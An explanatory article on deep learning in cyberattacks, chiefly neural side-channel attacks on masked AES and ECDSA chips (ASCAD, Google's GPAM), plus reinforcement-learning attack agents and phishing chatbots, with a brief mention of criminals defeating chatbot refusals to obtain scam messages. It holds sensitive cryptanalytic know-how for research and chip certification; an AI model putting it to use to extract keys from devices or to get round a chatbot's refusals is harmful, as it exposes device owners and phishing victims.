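# Deep learning used for cyberattacks: side-channel analysis, reinforcement-learning attack agents and phishing chatbots

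## The three uses and the terms needed to follow them

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses large artificial neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers that a training process sets from data. Most uses of deep learning are harmless or helpful, such as translation, medical imaging and spam filtering. Security researchers, and more recently criminals, have also used it for cyberattacks.

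The three uses have little in common except that each relies on a neural network. In side-channel analysis, the network processes physical signals from a chip, such as the power it draws or the radio waves it gives off, to help the attacker work out a secret key. An attack agent chooses actions to probe a computer system and break into it step by step. A phishing chatbot writes text that tricks a person into clicking a link or handing over a password.

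The three uses differ in how one can tell whether an attack worked. In side-channel analysis, the attacker can quickly check whether a guessed key is right by trying to decrypt something with it. A step taken by a reinforcement-learning agent may look useless until ten steps later. Whether a phishing message works depends on the reader, so testing it properly requires people.

Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023), in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, sorted the tasks that AI can do for an attacker into five kinds. Prediction, decision making and generation match side-channel analysis, attack agents and phishing text fairly well, respectively. The other two, analysis and retrieval, mostly concern finding and sifting information. In the literature, they found three reasons for an attacker to use AI: to reach more targets with fewer people, to attack faster and to succeed more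 often. They also note that some of these attacks are possible without AI, so the useful comparison is with what attackers could already do.

### Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI

Side-channel analysis, attack agents and phishing chatbots use AI to attack chips, networks and people respectively. A separate field, adversarial machine learning, studies attacks on AI systems themselves. For example, an attacker might change a few letters in a malicious email so that a filter lets it through, or slip false examples into the data a model will learn from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

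Writers use the terms inconsistently. Journalists and academics often treat "adversarial AI" and "offensive AI" as the same thing. Mirsky and colleagues use "offensive AI" for both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI, while Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, apply it to AI used to attack targets other than AI. NIST's draft guidelines of December 2025 list three separate tasks for defenders: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI.

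A chatbot can be both the target of an attack and a tool for carrying one out. Companies train their models to refuse requests for scam messages, so a criminal may first have to defeat that training, which is an attack on the AI. Vassilev and colleagues categorize such attacks as "misuse violations". When the criminal then sends the message to a victim, the AI is a tool again.

### Learning from labelled examples

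A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every point in a photograph, and the output the probabilities that it shows a cat or a dog. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The weights determine what the network does, and they start out random, so its first answers are no better than guesses.

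Training needs examples that each come with the right answer, called the label. The training program feeds in a photograph, looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the correct label, and computes a penalty, usually −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives one of about 4.6. The program then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of rounds, the network usually does well on the examples it has seen. It may only have memorised them, so researchers test it on labelled examples they kept out of training.

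An attacker has to obtain labels, which can be expensive or impractical to collect, as Mirsky and colleagues point out. A good test score indicates only how well a network handles examples like those in the test. A network trained on sharp daytime photographs may fail on blurred ones taken at night, and one trained on data from one chip may fail on another chip of the same model.

### Side channels

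A side channel is a physical by-product of computing that reveals something about the data a device is processing. NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. A chip's transistors draw current when they switch, and how many of them switch depends on the numbers passing through, so a sensitive meter on the supply line picks up slight differences between one number and another. The electromagnetic field around the chip carries the same signal, according to *Side-channel Attacks*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, and a probe can isolate the signal from one part of the chip. The US non-profit MITRE uses the term more widely in its *Side-Channel Attack*, which also covers deliberate disturbances such as voltage glitches and laser pulses. Neural networks mainly help with passive attacks, in which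 the attacker only measures.

A trace is one recording of a side channel, made while the device performs one operation. Plotted, it is a jagged line of perhaps thousands of measurements. It can leak secret information even when the encryption is mathematically sound.

In a profiled attack, the labels come from a second device, similar to the target, whose keys the attacker knows. The attacker records many traces from this device and uses the keys to calculate which number the chip was handling in each trace. That number is the label. The trained network then takes traces from the target and gives a probability to each possible value of a small piece of the secret, often a byte, which has 256 possible values. One trace is rarely enough to identify the right value, so the attacker combines the probabilities from many traces until one candidate stands out. Researchers commonly judge an attack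 by how many traces this takes.

Chip designers can respond with masking, a defence that splits each secret value into random shares so that no single share reveals it. If the secret is 200 and the arithmetic wraps round at 256, the chip might draw the random number 77 and work with 77 and 123 instead. The next time, it might draw 230, which makes the other share 226, since 230 + 226 − 256 = 200. Each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the secret, so an attacker has to extract information about both shares and combine it. Using more shares, known as higher-order masking, makes this harder.

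Three published cases involve using neural networks to attack protected chips. ASCAD is a public collection of traces from a chip running the AES encryption standard. GPAM is a Google model built to attack several protected chips. A 2022 attack targeted a masked version of Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

### Reinforcement learning and attack agents

Nobody can label the right move at every point of a break-in, because several moves might work and the value of each depends on what follows. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such labels. A program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks one of the available actions. It then receives the reward, which is a number, and the new state. According to the 1996 survey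 *Reinforcement Learning*, the main difference from learning with labelled examples is that the agent is told the immediate reward but not which action would have been best in the long run.

The rule by which an agent chooses its next action is its policy. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on automated theorem proving, writes it in the standard way as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and often counts later rewards for less:

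*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ at 0.9, an action that brings 1 point at once and nothing afterwards is worth 1. An action that brings nothing for two steps and 10 points on the third is worth 0.81 × 10, or 8.1. A trained agent should therefore put up with some fruitless steps on the way to a large reward, and a break-in is mostly fruitless steps.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. For an attack on an office network, the state might list the machines the agent has found and the ones it controls. The actions might include scanning a machine or trying a password found earlier, and the reward might be points for each machine gained, minus a small penalty for each step. A person chooses how points are awarded, and training favours whatever earns them, whether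 or not a real intruder would care about it.

At first the agent acts almost at random, and it may need many thousands of attempts, most of which fail. Training on a live network would be slow, easy to notice and destructive, so researchers often use a simulator, an abstract model of a network that contains no real software to attack.

An attack agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of attack steps without a person directing each one. Some agents learn their policy by reinforcement learning, as in the simulators CyberBattleSim and NASim, or in a 2021 project whose agent sought administrator rights on Windows 7. In others, a language model chooses each step by writing the next command as text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested such agents in 2026. These tests often take place in a cyber range, an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for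 practising and testing attacks. Human professionals do similar work in a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.

### Language models and phishing

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one of the more likely fragments, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this to build up a message. The first round of training needs no human labelling, because the next word in any existing text serves as the label. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and with rewards for answers that people or other models rate highly, which is reinforcement learning again. This further training turns a program that continues text into a chatbot that follows instructions but refuses some of them.

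It is hard to make a chatbot refuse to write phishing messages without also refusing legitimate ones, because a fake request from a company's IT department may match a real one word for word, except for the link.

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a link, giving up a password or sending money. Nearly all the definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry concern stolen information; *Phishing attacks*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), adds malicious software and money transfers. A mass campaign sends emails indiscriminately to millions of inboxes. Spear phishing uses facts about the target to make the message more believable. In MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), that target can be a person, a company or a whole industry. The narrower sense, a message written for one recipient from facts about that person, matters most for language models because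 a model might take over the work of researching and writing to each victim. A 2026 field experiment examined such personalised phishing. WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker marketed to criminals, is the best-known tool sold for this work.

Researchers often measure phishing by its click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link in a message. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argued that organisations should expect click rates to vary with how hard a message is for its audience to spot, and that messages that fit the reader's work are much harder to spot. A fake delivery notice will probably catch more people in a warehouse than in a law firm, whoever wrote it. NIST warns that a low rate may only mean that the email was too easy to spot or resembled an earlier exercise. So a rate of 20 per cent in one trial and 10 per cent in another is poor evidence of whether a human or a machine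 wrote the better message. A fair comparison sends both kinds of message to similar people under the same conditions. Even then, the click rate doesn't show how many recipients went on to give away their passwords.

### Four stages of demonstration

Published attacks differ greatly in how close they came to a real victim, so it helps to sort them into four stages by what each attack ran against. The examples are invented.

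| Stage | What the attack runs against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simulation or stored data | A student downloads old traces from a smart card and trains a network that finds the card's key in them. |
| 2 | A laboratory device or cyber range | An engineer buys the same type of card, wires it up on a bench and recovers the key from fresh traces. |
| 3 | Real people or live systems, in an authorised trial | A hospital lets researchers send its staff chatbot-written emails with a harmless link and count the clicks. |
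| 4 | Real targets, without permission | A gang sends a chatbot-written invoice to a building firm, and the accountant pays it. |

Success at one stage does not establish success at the next, because each move removes some help the attacker had before. With stored traces, someone has already found a good spot for the probe, started each recording at the right instant and noted the keys. A simulator makes the task even easier because its rules determine whether an action succeeds, while real software can crash, stall or return output that fits none of the categories in the agent's training.

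An engineer testing a card on a bench owns it, can open its casing and can make it repeat an operation as often as necessary, whereas an attacker can do none of this with a bank card in a stranger's pocket. Cyber ranges are similarly unrealistic, because their builders often plant a way in and may leave out the staff who would notice an intruder. Mehra and colleagues report a complaint that most AI security experiments rely too heavily on artificial environments for their results to carry over into practice. The complaint was about attacks on AI systems, but it applies equally to attacks that use AI.

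A trial on real people or live systems meets that objection, but permission gives the researchers advantages that a criminal lacks. An employer that has agreed to a phishing trial may set its mail filter to let the messages through, and the researchers can stop at a harmless page. A criminal risks arrest and has to get past the filter, run a convincing website and then use the stolen password. The NCSC points out that a password alone is not enough to open an account that also requires a second login check.

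The stages are ordered by how close they are to real harm, but a use can skip some. Criminals can start using a chatbot the week it appears, even if no trial has tested it. Evidence that they use it may not show whether it helps them, since the gang with the invoice might have done as well writing its own. Criminals and intelligence agencies also have good reason to keep quiet about a method that works, so a method publicly known only from laboratory tests may have reached a later stage in secret.

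## ASCAD: neural networks against masked AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the usual choice for encrypting data and the usual target in side-channel research. Researchers began using deep networks for side-channel attacks in 2016. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Picek, Perin and colleagues (2023) counted 183 papers published on the subject over six years.

Early results were hard to reproduce or compare because many researchers kept their networks' settings secret and there was no common target for testing. Prouff, Strullu and colleagues, from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the French research institute CEA, set out to fix both problems in *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* (2018). They published the program that ran on their target chip, the recorded traces and some sample code under the name ASCAD. ANSSI wanted the dataset to do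 for this field what MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had done for machine learning. Networks tested on ASCAD can use the same traces, so if one needs half as many as another to find the key, the difference can't come from a better probe or a weaker chip.

### What the team recorded

*Deep learning for side-channel analysis and introduction to ASCAD database* (Benadjila, Prouff and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the paper, describes the set-up. The target was an ATMega8515, a simple 8-bit microcontroller, running an AES program that the team had written. A sensor made of copper coils picked up the chip's radio emissions during the first of AES's rounds of scrambling. The team recorded 100,000 traces of 100,000 measurements each, then kept 60,000 traces and cut each one down to 700 measurements around the handling of a single byte. Researchers train their networks on 50,000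 of these and test them on the other 10,000.

The program used first-order masking, which splits each secret value into two shares that combine by XOR. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If the secret is 1101 and the random mask is 0110, the other share is 1011. The team left the first two of the 16 key bytes without effective masking so that people could try elementary attacks on them. Experiments on masking usually target the third byte, for which the team checked that no single measurement revealed the unmasked value.

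All 60,000 traces use the same key. According to *Strive to Fail*, Rezaeezade's (2026) doctoral thesis on side-channel testing, a companion set has 200,000 training traces with varying keys and 100,000 test traces with a fixed key. Masure and Strullu (2021) then introduced a harder target, ASCADv2, in *Side Channel Analysis against the ANSSI's protected AES implementation on ARM*. It holds recordings of 800,000 encryptions on a more modern chip, which uses more complex masking and shuffles the order of its operations.

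### From traces to a key

A 16-byte AES key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. But each byte has only 256, so an attacker who can test the bytes separately has only 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates to test.

Early in the encryption, the chip combines a byte of the message, *p*, with a byte of the key, *k*, and looks up the result in a fixed public table called the S-box:

*z* = S(*p* ⊕ *k*)

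The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. The result, *z*, is an intermediate value, a number the chip handles while encrypting the message. Attacks of this kind generally assume that the attacker knows *p*. On the copy device the attacker also knows *k*, so *z* can serve as the label, and the trained network gives a probability to each of its 256 possible values.

Benadjila and colleagues advise against training the network to output the key byte directly, because it would then also have to learn the S-box, which the attacker already knows.

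On the target device, *k* is unknown. For each trace, the attacker goes through all 256 candidates for *k*, works out the *z* that each would have produced from the known message byte, and looks up the probability that the network gave to that *z*. A candidate's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all *N* traces:

score(*k*) = log *q*₁(*z*₁) + log *q*₂(*z*₂) + … + log *q*ₙ(*z*ₙ)

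Here *q*₁(*z*₁) is the probability that the network assigned, from the first trace, to the value that candidate *k* predicts for it, and so on up to trace *n* = *N*. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities but avoids numbers too small for a computer to store. The right candidate always predicts the value that the chip handled, while a wrong candidate predicts some other value, which changes with the message, and so scores no better than chance over many traces.

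This means the network can be almost useless on any one trace. Random guessing gives each value a probability of 1/256, or 0.39 per cent. Suppose each trace, on average, favours the right candidate over any given rival by a factor of 1.1, roughly the ratio of 0.43 to 0.39 per cent. After 10 traces the combined factor is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and the attacker still knows very little. After 100 traces it is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. If the right candidate led all 255 rivals by that factor, its probability would be about 98 per cent, even though many individual traces would still favour a wrong candidate. With a weaker signal, giving a factor of only 1.01, the attacker would need about 960 traces to reach the same probability.

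Profiled attacks are older than deep learning. In a template attack, introduced in 2002, the attacker assumes that the measurements for each value of *z* follow a bell curve, and estimates its average and spread from the copy device. The attacker usually has to select the most informative measurements first. A neural network doesn't require an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and can process a long stretch of the trace without this selection.

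On ASCAD, Benadjila and colleagues' best networks beat template attacks. The most useful type was the convolutional network, which slides the same small filters along the whole trace, so it can recognise a pattern that comes slightly early or late. Convolutional networks did about as well as simpler ones on perfectly aligned traces, and better when the team shifted the traces out of alignment. Of three designs the team borrowed from image recognition, one worked very well and two seemed to extract nothing about the key. Running all the comparisons took about 12 days on three gaming graphics cards.

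### Guessing entropy

To measure how well an attack works, researchers rank the 256 candidates by score and record the rank of the right one. A single ranking depends partly on luck, so they repeat the attack with different traces and average the ranks to get the guessing entropy. If five attacks put the right byte in places 1, 1, 2, 1 and 5, the guessing entropy is 2. Pure guesswork would give 128.5, and a value of 1 means that the right byte came first every time. Some papers count from 0 instead. Rezaeezade averages over 100 attacks. Trace counts in the literature usually refer to the smallest number of traces that brings the guessing entropy to its minimum.

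A network can reach a good guessing entropy without learning anything about the chip. *Is it Really Broken?* (Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an attack on ASCADv2 that its creators had presented as the best so far. The guessing entropy had fallen as it should, but the network had learned only that some intermediate values occurred more often than others in the data, and nothing from the side channel.

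For example, a network could ignore the trace and always give a slightly higher probability to the most common values. Only the right key predicts those values as often as they occurred, so it would still tend to rank first. Rousselot and colleagues proposed checking for such imbalances before training and using a different score that cancels their effect.

### How a network gets round masking

Masking should defeat any attack that looks at one moment of the trace at a time. For example, a one-bit secret is split into two shares that are equal (0 and 0, or 1 and 1) if the secret is 0 and different (0 and 1, or 1 and 0) if it is 1. Each share is 1 half the time, whatever the secret is. So even if the chip draws slightly more current when it handles a 1, the average current at the moment it handles either share is the same for both secrets, and recording more traces won't change that.

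However, the current is the same at both moments when the secret is 0, and different when it is 1. Before neural networks, analysts could exploit this by combining the two measurements into one number and running their statistics on it. But they had to find the right two moments among thousands, and the combined number contained the noise of both. Each extra share adds another noisy measurement, and the effort needed for an attack grows exponentially with the number of shares, as Rezaeezade explains.

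A neural network can learn to combine the shares during training. The attacker doesn't have to supply the masks or the positions of the shares in the trace. The label is still *z*, the unmasked value. One share alone doesn't help to predict *z*, so the penalty falls only once the network starts to use both. Because each layer applies a non-linear function to its sums, later layers can respond to whether two signals match, which no weighted sum of the raw measurements could do.

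In *It's Not Just a Phase*, Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) looked inside networks that had learned to do this on three public datasets, including ASCAD. A network training on masked chips often makes no visible progress for a while and then improves abruptly. The researchers examined the networks just after these jumps to find out what had changed.

The clearest case came from a dataset released for a 2018 contest, where the signal mostly reflected how many of a byte's eight bits were 1s. After the first jump, the network could tell intermediate values with many 1s from those with few. After the second, it could also tell odd counts from even ones. The counts for the two shares are enough to determine whether the intermediate value's count is odd or even, because if one share has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number, their XOR always has an odd number.

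When the researchers plotted the main patterns in the network's internal activity, the traces formed a grid, with one share's count varying along one direction and the other share's count along the other. They then fixed one of these directions inside the network and used the change in its output to estimate the hidden share for each trace. This is fairly strong evidence that the network was estimating both shares and combining them, since interfering with one estimate changed the output as this explanation predicted.

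The result on ASCAD was messier. The signal came mostly from the two lowest bits of each value, and the grid was three by three instead of the ideal four by four. Intervening in the same way changed the network's output, but the researchers couldn't yet extract the masks accurately.

Laboratories that certify chips can use this method to help designers work out what to repair, because the recovered shares show which operations leak and when. A network that only finds the key proves that the chip leaks but doesn't show the designer what to fix. The method works only on a network that has already broken one byte of the key. An attacker with such a network could also benefit, because some programs use the same mask for several bytes, and recovering it once makes the remaining bytes easier to break.

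### How many traces an attack needs

Attacks that don't use a copy of the target device can need millions of traces, according to Picek and colleagues. The security company eShard used classical statistics on its own recordings of a masked and shuffled AES program. It needed about 60,000 traces to recover the key, and even after 100,000 traces the correct value of one key byte was not ranked first.

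In *Give Me 5 Minutes*, Bronchain, Cassiers and Standaert (2021) recovered the full ASCAD key from a single trace, the recording of one encryption. Profiling and the attack together took less than five minutes. Although ASCAD was built to study deep learning, they used well-known statistical techniques instead and still improved greatly on the best earlier attacks.

In 2023, Wu, Perin and Picek wrote that neural networks had also broken both the fixed-key and changing-key versions of ASCAD with a single measurement, though researchers had thought them difficult only a few years before. *SoK*, a newer survey of the field by Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek (2025, revised June 2026), reports that the best neural attacks can break several targets with one measurement each and need very little manual preparation of the data.

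The one-trace figure counts only recordings from the target, and the attacker has already trained on many labelled traces, up to 50,000 for the original ASCAD. The results are therefore less alarming than they look beside the international standard ISO/IEC 17825, under which testers must find no flaw after measuring 10,000 or 100,000 traces, depending on the security level. The target is also a small, simple chip with the lowest order of masking, so the results give little evidence of how well a modern chip with more shares and several other defences would resist these attacks. Because the best attacks already need only one trace, the minimum possible, the original dataset can no longer show much difference between them.

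A processor in a full computer is a much noisier target. Bhasin, Boyapally and Jap, in *Reality Check on Side-Channels*, attacked AES on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, while its operating system ran in the background. A classical correlation attack failed, but a neural network recovered the key. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods, because only the network used profiling.

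The researchers also had full control of the machine. They wrote the encryption program, removed the metal cover from the processor, and inserted pauses around the encryption while they looked for a good place to put the probe. They then discarded more than 80 per cent of the traces because the timing was off. Their attack belongs to the second stage of demonstration, which uses a laboratory device, while most work on ASCAD belongs to the first, which uses stored data.

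### From one chip to another

The team at ANSSI used its knowledge of the masks, which a real attacker would not have, to choose which 700 of the 100,000 measurements to keep.

The training and test traces also come from the same physical chip. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) treats attacks of this kind as more useful for proving that a new method works than as something an attacker could carry out. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that security laboratories often use a single device on purpose, to test the worst case. This makes sense for certification, since a chip that withstands the worst case should withstand a real attacker, but it also means that a successful laboratory attack may overstate the danger.

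How much a single-device test overstates the danger of an attack depends on how alike the training and target devices are. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) reports that such tests can exaggerate an attack's accuracy by a factor of ten. Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) write in *s-MDM* that neural attacks often fail badly on unseen hardware because of differences in circuit-board wiring, small manufacturing variations between chips, and changes in measurement noise. However, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, cite an experiment in which a network trained on one device attacked others with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy.

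These findings are compatible if the devices in the successful experiment were close copies. Sayadi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained some networks on recordings from several real devices and others on artificial traces, which a second network had generated to imitate the differences between devices. The real recordings worked better when the target was electrically identical to the training devices, but the artificial traces gave more reliable results on a board with a different layout and measurement set-up.

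An attacker targeting a general-purpose microcontroller may be able to get a copy with a known key just by buying another one and loading the same program. This is harder if the manufacturer has locked a secret key into every unit it sells and hasn't published the program. Some methods don't need a copy, and Rezaeezade tested one that also doesn't require the attacker to know the messages. However, attackers without this knowledge generally need more traces or a cleaner signal.

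Finally, someone has to get close to the target. Most attacks have used a probe on or very near the chip. Mothukuri and Parizi cite a laboratory experiment that used consumer equipment to recover keys from radio emissions from 25 metres away, but the signal weakens with distance, and an ordinary building has far more interference than a laboratory.

Researchers have broken commercial products this way. One team extracted the secret from a Google Titan security key, a small device for logging in to accounts, with the help of a machine-learning method that sorts unlabelled measurements into groups. But Picek and colleagues considered the attack of little practical relevance and thought its main purpose was to raise awareness of what the strongest attackers could do.

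### Few datasets and fragile results

Much of what researchers know about neural side-channel attacks comes from a handful of public datasets. Rezaeezade used nine in her thesis, one of which is no longer available online. Bhasin and colleagues complain that classical attacks still succeed on many of the public datasets, so these datasets are poor evidence of what deep learning adds. Heavy reuse can also make results misleading. If hundreds of people tune their networks until they do well on the same 10,000 test traces, some will find settings that suit those traces but work less well on others.

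Much of the difficulty is in choosing a network's settings before training, such as the number and type of layers and the size of each weight adjustment. A network that works on one chip may fail on another. Picek and colleagues named this tuning as the main disadvantage of deep learning in side-channel analysis, and it is one reason for the interest in Google's GPAM, a single model for several chips. In Rezaeezade's experiments, adding training traces sometimes failed to improve a network with badly chosen settings, and sometimes made it worse.

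Since ANSSI released ASCAD, researchers have been able to use the same traces, and many also publish their code. But Karayalcin and colleagues conclude in their survey that fully reproducing published results is difficult and takes a careful experimental set-up. Training starts from random weights, so running the same program twice on the same traces can produce two different networks, one of which may need far fewer traces to find the key.

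## Google's GPAM: one model against several hardened chips

Most attacks on ASCAD relied on an expert to trim each trace to its useful part and tune a network for that one chip. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's attempt to automate both tasks. Its system, GPAM (Generalized Power Analysis Model), takes the entire raw oscilloscope trace as input.

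In *GPAM*, the slides for a 2024 conference talk, Král, Picod and Bursztein promised to break two kinds of cryptography "with a single model". Only the network's basic design stays the same across targets, and each new target needs its own traces and training.

### Long traces and intermediate answers

ASCAD's cropped traces have 700 measurements each, while the Google team's longest traces have 17.5 million. GPAM processes traces with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which compares every part of its input with every other part. This suits masked chips, which may handle two shares of a secret millions of measurements apart.

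The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of parts compared, so comparing every measurement in a trace of 4 million with all the others would take about 16 trillion comparisons. GPAM therefore cuts the trace into patches and condenses each patch before comparing them. With 2,000 patches, this takes 4 million comparisons.

During training, GPAM also learns to predict the shares and random numbers that the defence used, and it feeds these predictions into its prediction of the secret. In one test on a masked chip, a network trained on the secret alone got the first byte right 0.39 per cent of the time, the same as random guessing. Training it to predict the two shares as well raised its accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and feeding those predictions forward raised it to about 85 per cent. Accuracy on the two shares rose first, one after the other, and accuracy on the secret began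 to rise only after that.

The drawback is that training requires the shares as labels. Bursztein and colleagues call this the white-box setting and use it for most of their tests, because a chip's designers and certifiers know the shares, but an outside attacker often doesn't. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows only the inputs and outputs of the cryptographic operation.

### Four defences for digital signatures

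The main tests targeted ECDSA, a widely used method of signing data with elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number *k* and multiplies a fixed point on the curve, *G*, by it. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The chip gets *r* from the result of the multiplication, and *s* from

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* · *d*) mod *n*

where *h* is a digest of the message, *n* is a fixed public number and *d* is the secret key. Anyone who has the message and its signature knows everything in this equation except *k* and *d*, so an attacker who learns *k* can calculate *d*. But *k* changes every time, so the attacker can't add up evidence about it over many traces, as in an attack on AES.

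The team programmed four versions of the multiplication for the NXP K82F, a microcontroller with a built-in cryptographic accelerator. The weakest version only makes the multiplication always take the same time, which stops timing attacks but not power analysis. Additive masking splits *k* into two shares that add up to it and multiplies *G* by each. Multiplicative masking divides *k* by a random number and uses the quotient and remainder, as in 1,000 = 30 × 33 + 10. The combined defence splits *k* additively and then divides each share by another random number.

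Specialists had considered such masks safe if the random number was at least half as long as *n*, so at least 128 bits here. The team's masks were all 128 or 256 bits long.

The table gives GPAM's white-box results for three of the 32 bytes of *k*. The team tested only these three to save computing time. The percentages are how often GPAM's first guess was right on traces from a second chip of the same type, which was not used in training.

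| Defence | Measurements per trace | Training traces | First byte | Middle byte | Last byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time only | 1.6 million | 57,344 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Additive masking | 5 million | 194,544 | 78.8% | 93.2% | 93.0% |
| Multiplicative masking | 10 million | 122,880 | 66.2% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| Combined masking | 17.5 million | 122,880 | 8.6% | not reported | 0.4% |

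GPAM recovered no information about the middle byte under multiplicative masking or the last byte under the combined defence. Stronger defences also made the traces slower to record, taking several weeks for the unmasked version and months for the combined one, whose dataset fills 3.7 terabytes. Accuracy against the combined defence only began to rise once the team trained on about 110,000 traces, so more data would probably have improved it.

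According to Král and colleagues, two earlier types of network did no better than chance against additive masking. ConvNeXt, a newer image-recognition network, came close to GPAM there, with 74.5 per cent, but reached only 14 per cent against multiplicative masking and failed against the combined defence.

### From four bits to the whole key

Predicting the first byte correctly just 8.6 per cent of the time can still be a threat, because a mathematical technique called a lattice attack can work out *d* from a few bits of each *k*, given enough signatures. If the top four bits of each *k* are known, about 80 signatures are enough, which together supply 320 bits of information about a 256-bit key.

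The top four bits are much easier to predict than the full byte. GPAM predicted them correctly 94.8 per cent of the time under additive masking, 96.4 per cent under multiplicative masking and 71.9 per cent under the combined defence. Many of its wrong guesses for the full byte must therefore have been close to the true value.

However, a lattice attack tolerates almost no errors. A random set of 80 guesses is entirely correct about once in 70 tries at 94.8 per cent accuracy, and about once in 300 billion at 71.9 per cent. The team therefore favoured traces on which GPAM's first choice scored well above its second, and tried new sets until one revealed the key. The combined defence required further selection rules, which the team found partly by trial and error.

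Bursztein and colleagues recovered the key under all three masked defences, using a pool of about 7,800 traces for each. They believe they were the first to do this with masks of the recommended length.

The attack took place in a laboratory, the second stage of demonstration, and its last step was partly simulated. The chip performed the multiplications but never signed a message, and the team treated the recordings as if they came from signatures made with one key. A real attacker would have to record thousands of signatures from the victim's device. Using a second chip answers one objection to the original ASCAD results, though the two chips were close copies on the same kind of board.

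The black-box results were much weaker. GPAM did no better than chance against additive masking or the combined defence. Against multiplicative masking it got the first byte right 22.8 per cent of the time, which was still enough to recover the key after about 15 minutes of calculation on a desktop computer. The team suspect that mask length explains the difference, since the additive mask had 256 random bits and the multiplicative one 128.

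### Results on AES

The team tested GPAM on ASCADv2, the masked and shuffled successor to ASCAD, to see whether the same design would work on a different algorithm. They trained it on 640,000 traces, using all one million measurements in each, whereas Masure and Strullu had first selected the 15,000 most useful. GPAM needed about 80 traces to find the key, compared with 60 for the earlier attack. It identified one of the masks every time and the shuffled order about 95 per cent of the time, but the masked output of the S-box only 1.2 per cent of the time. That is slightly better than chance, and the advantage adds up over many traces.

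GPAM did not recover the full key from SMAesH, a masked AES circuit on two reprogrammable chips. Cassiers and Momin write in *The SMAesH dataset* that they added no defence besides masking and adjusted their equipment to pick up as much leakage as possible, because a very hard target would be of little use to researchers. A 2023 contest required attackers to narrow the possible keys to fewer than 2⁶⁸, and the best attacks needed 290,000 traces for one chip and 901,000 for the other. With the same numbers of traces, GPAM left between 2⁷⁰ and 2⁹⁰ possible keys on the first chip and about 2⁹⁰ on the second, where it fully recovered four of the 16 key bytes. 2⁹⁰ is about 4 million times the contest's threshold. Král and colleagues acknowledge that GPAM doesn't match the best hand-crafted attacks.

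A simpler design has since outperformed GPAM on the original ASCAD chip. *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets* (Gammell and Roy, 2026) used an ordinary transformer and changed only its input and output layers. On the version of ASCAD with changing keys, the model identified the usual target byte from a single trace 99.97 per cent of the time, compared with 95.94 per cent for GPAM. It also predicts all 16 bytes at once, and training takes at most 3.34 hours on one graphics card once the settings are known.

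Gammell and Roy warn that they didn't match the two systems for computing power or tuning, so the better score may not come from a better design. They tested only AES with first-order masking. No outside team appears to have published a replication of GPAM's elliptic-curve results.

### Cheaper tests and cheaper attacks

Bursztein and colleagues present GPAM as a tool for chip designers. Engineers need to learn about a leak within hours or days, while they can still change the design, and hiring side-channel specialists to test every version is expensive. The team wants engineers without that training to be able to run the tests themselves, and specialists to handle the most valuable targets with custom attacks.

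Adapting GPAM to a new target means adjusting eight settings, and a program can search for good values. For ASCADv2, the search took 29 days on one graphics card, or less than four days on a server with eight. The team put its cost at under $2,500 at 2023 prices. That excludes recording the traces and the final training, which took from one hour for the unmasked signatures to 150 hours for the combined defence.

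The team released their models and data under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, so others could check the results and build on them. The downloads have been available since September 2024 through *SCAAML* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2019), Google's software collection for side-channel attacks. The team had chosen to attack research programs instead of commercial products, so they had no manufacturer to warn before the release.

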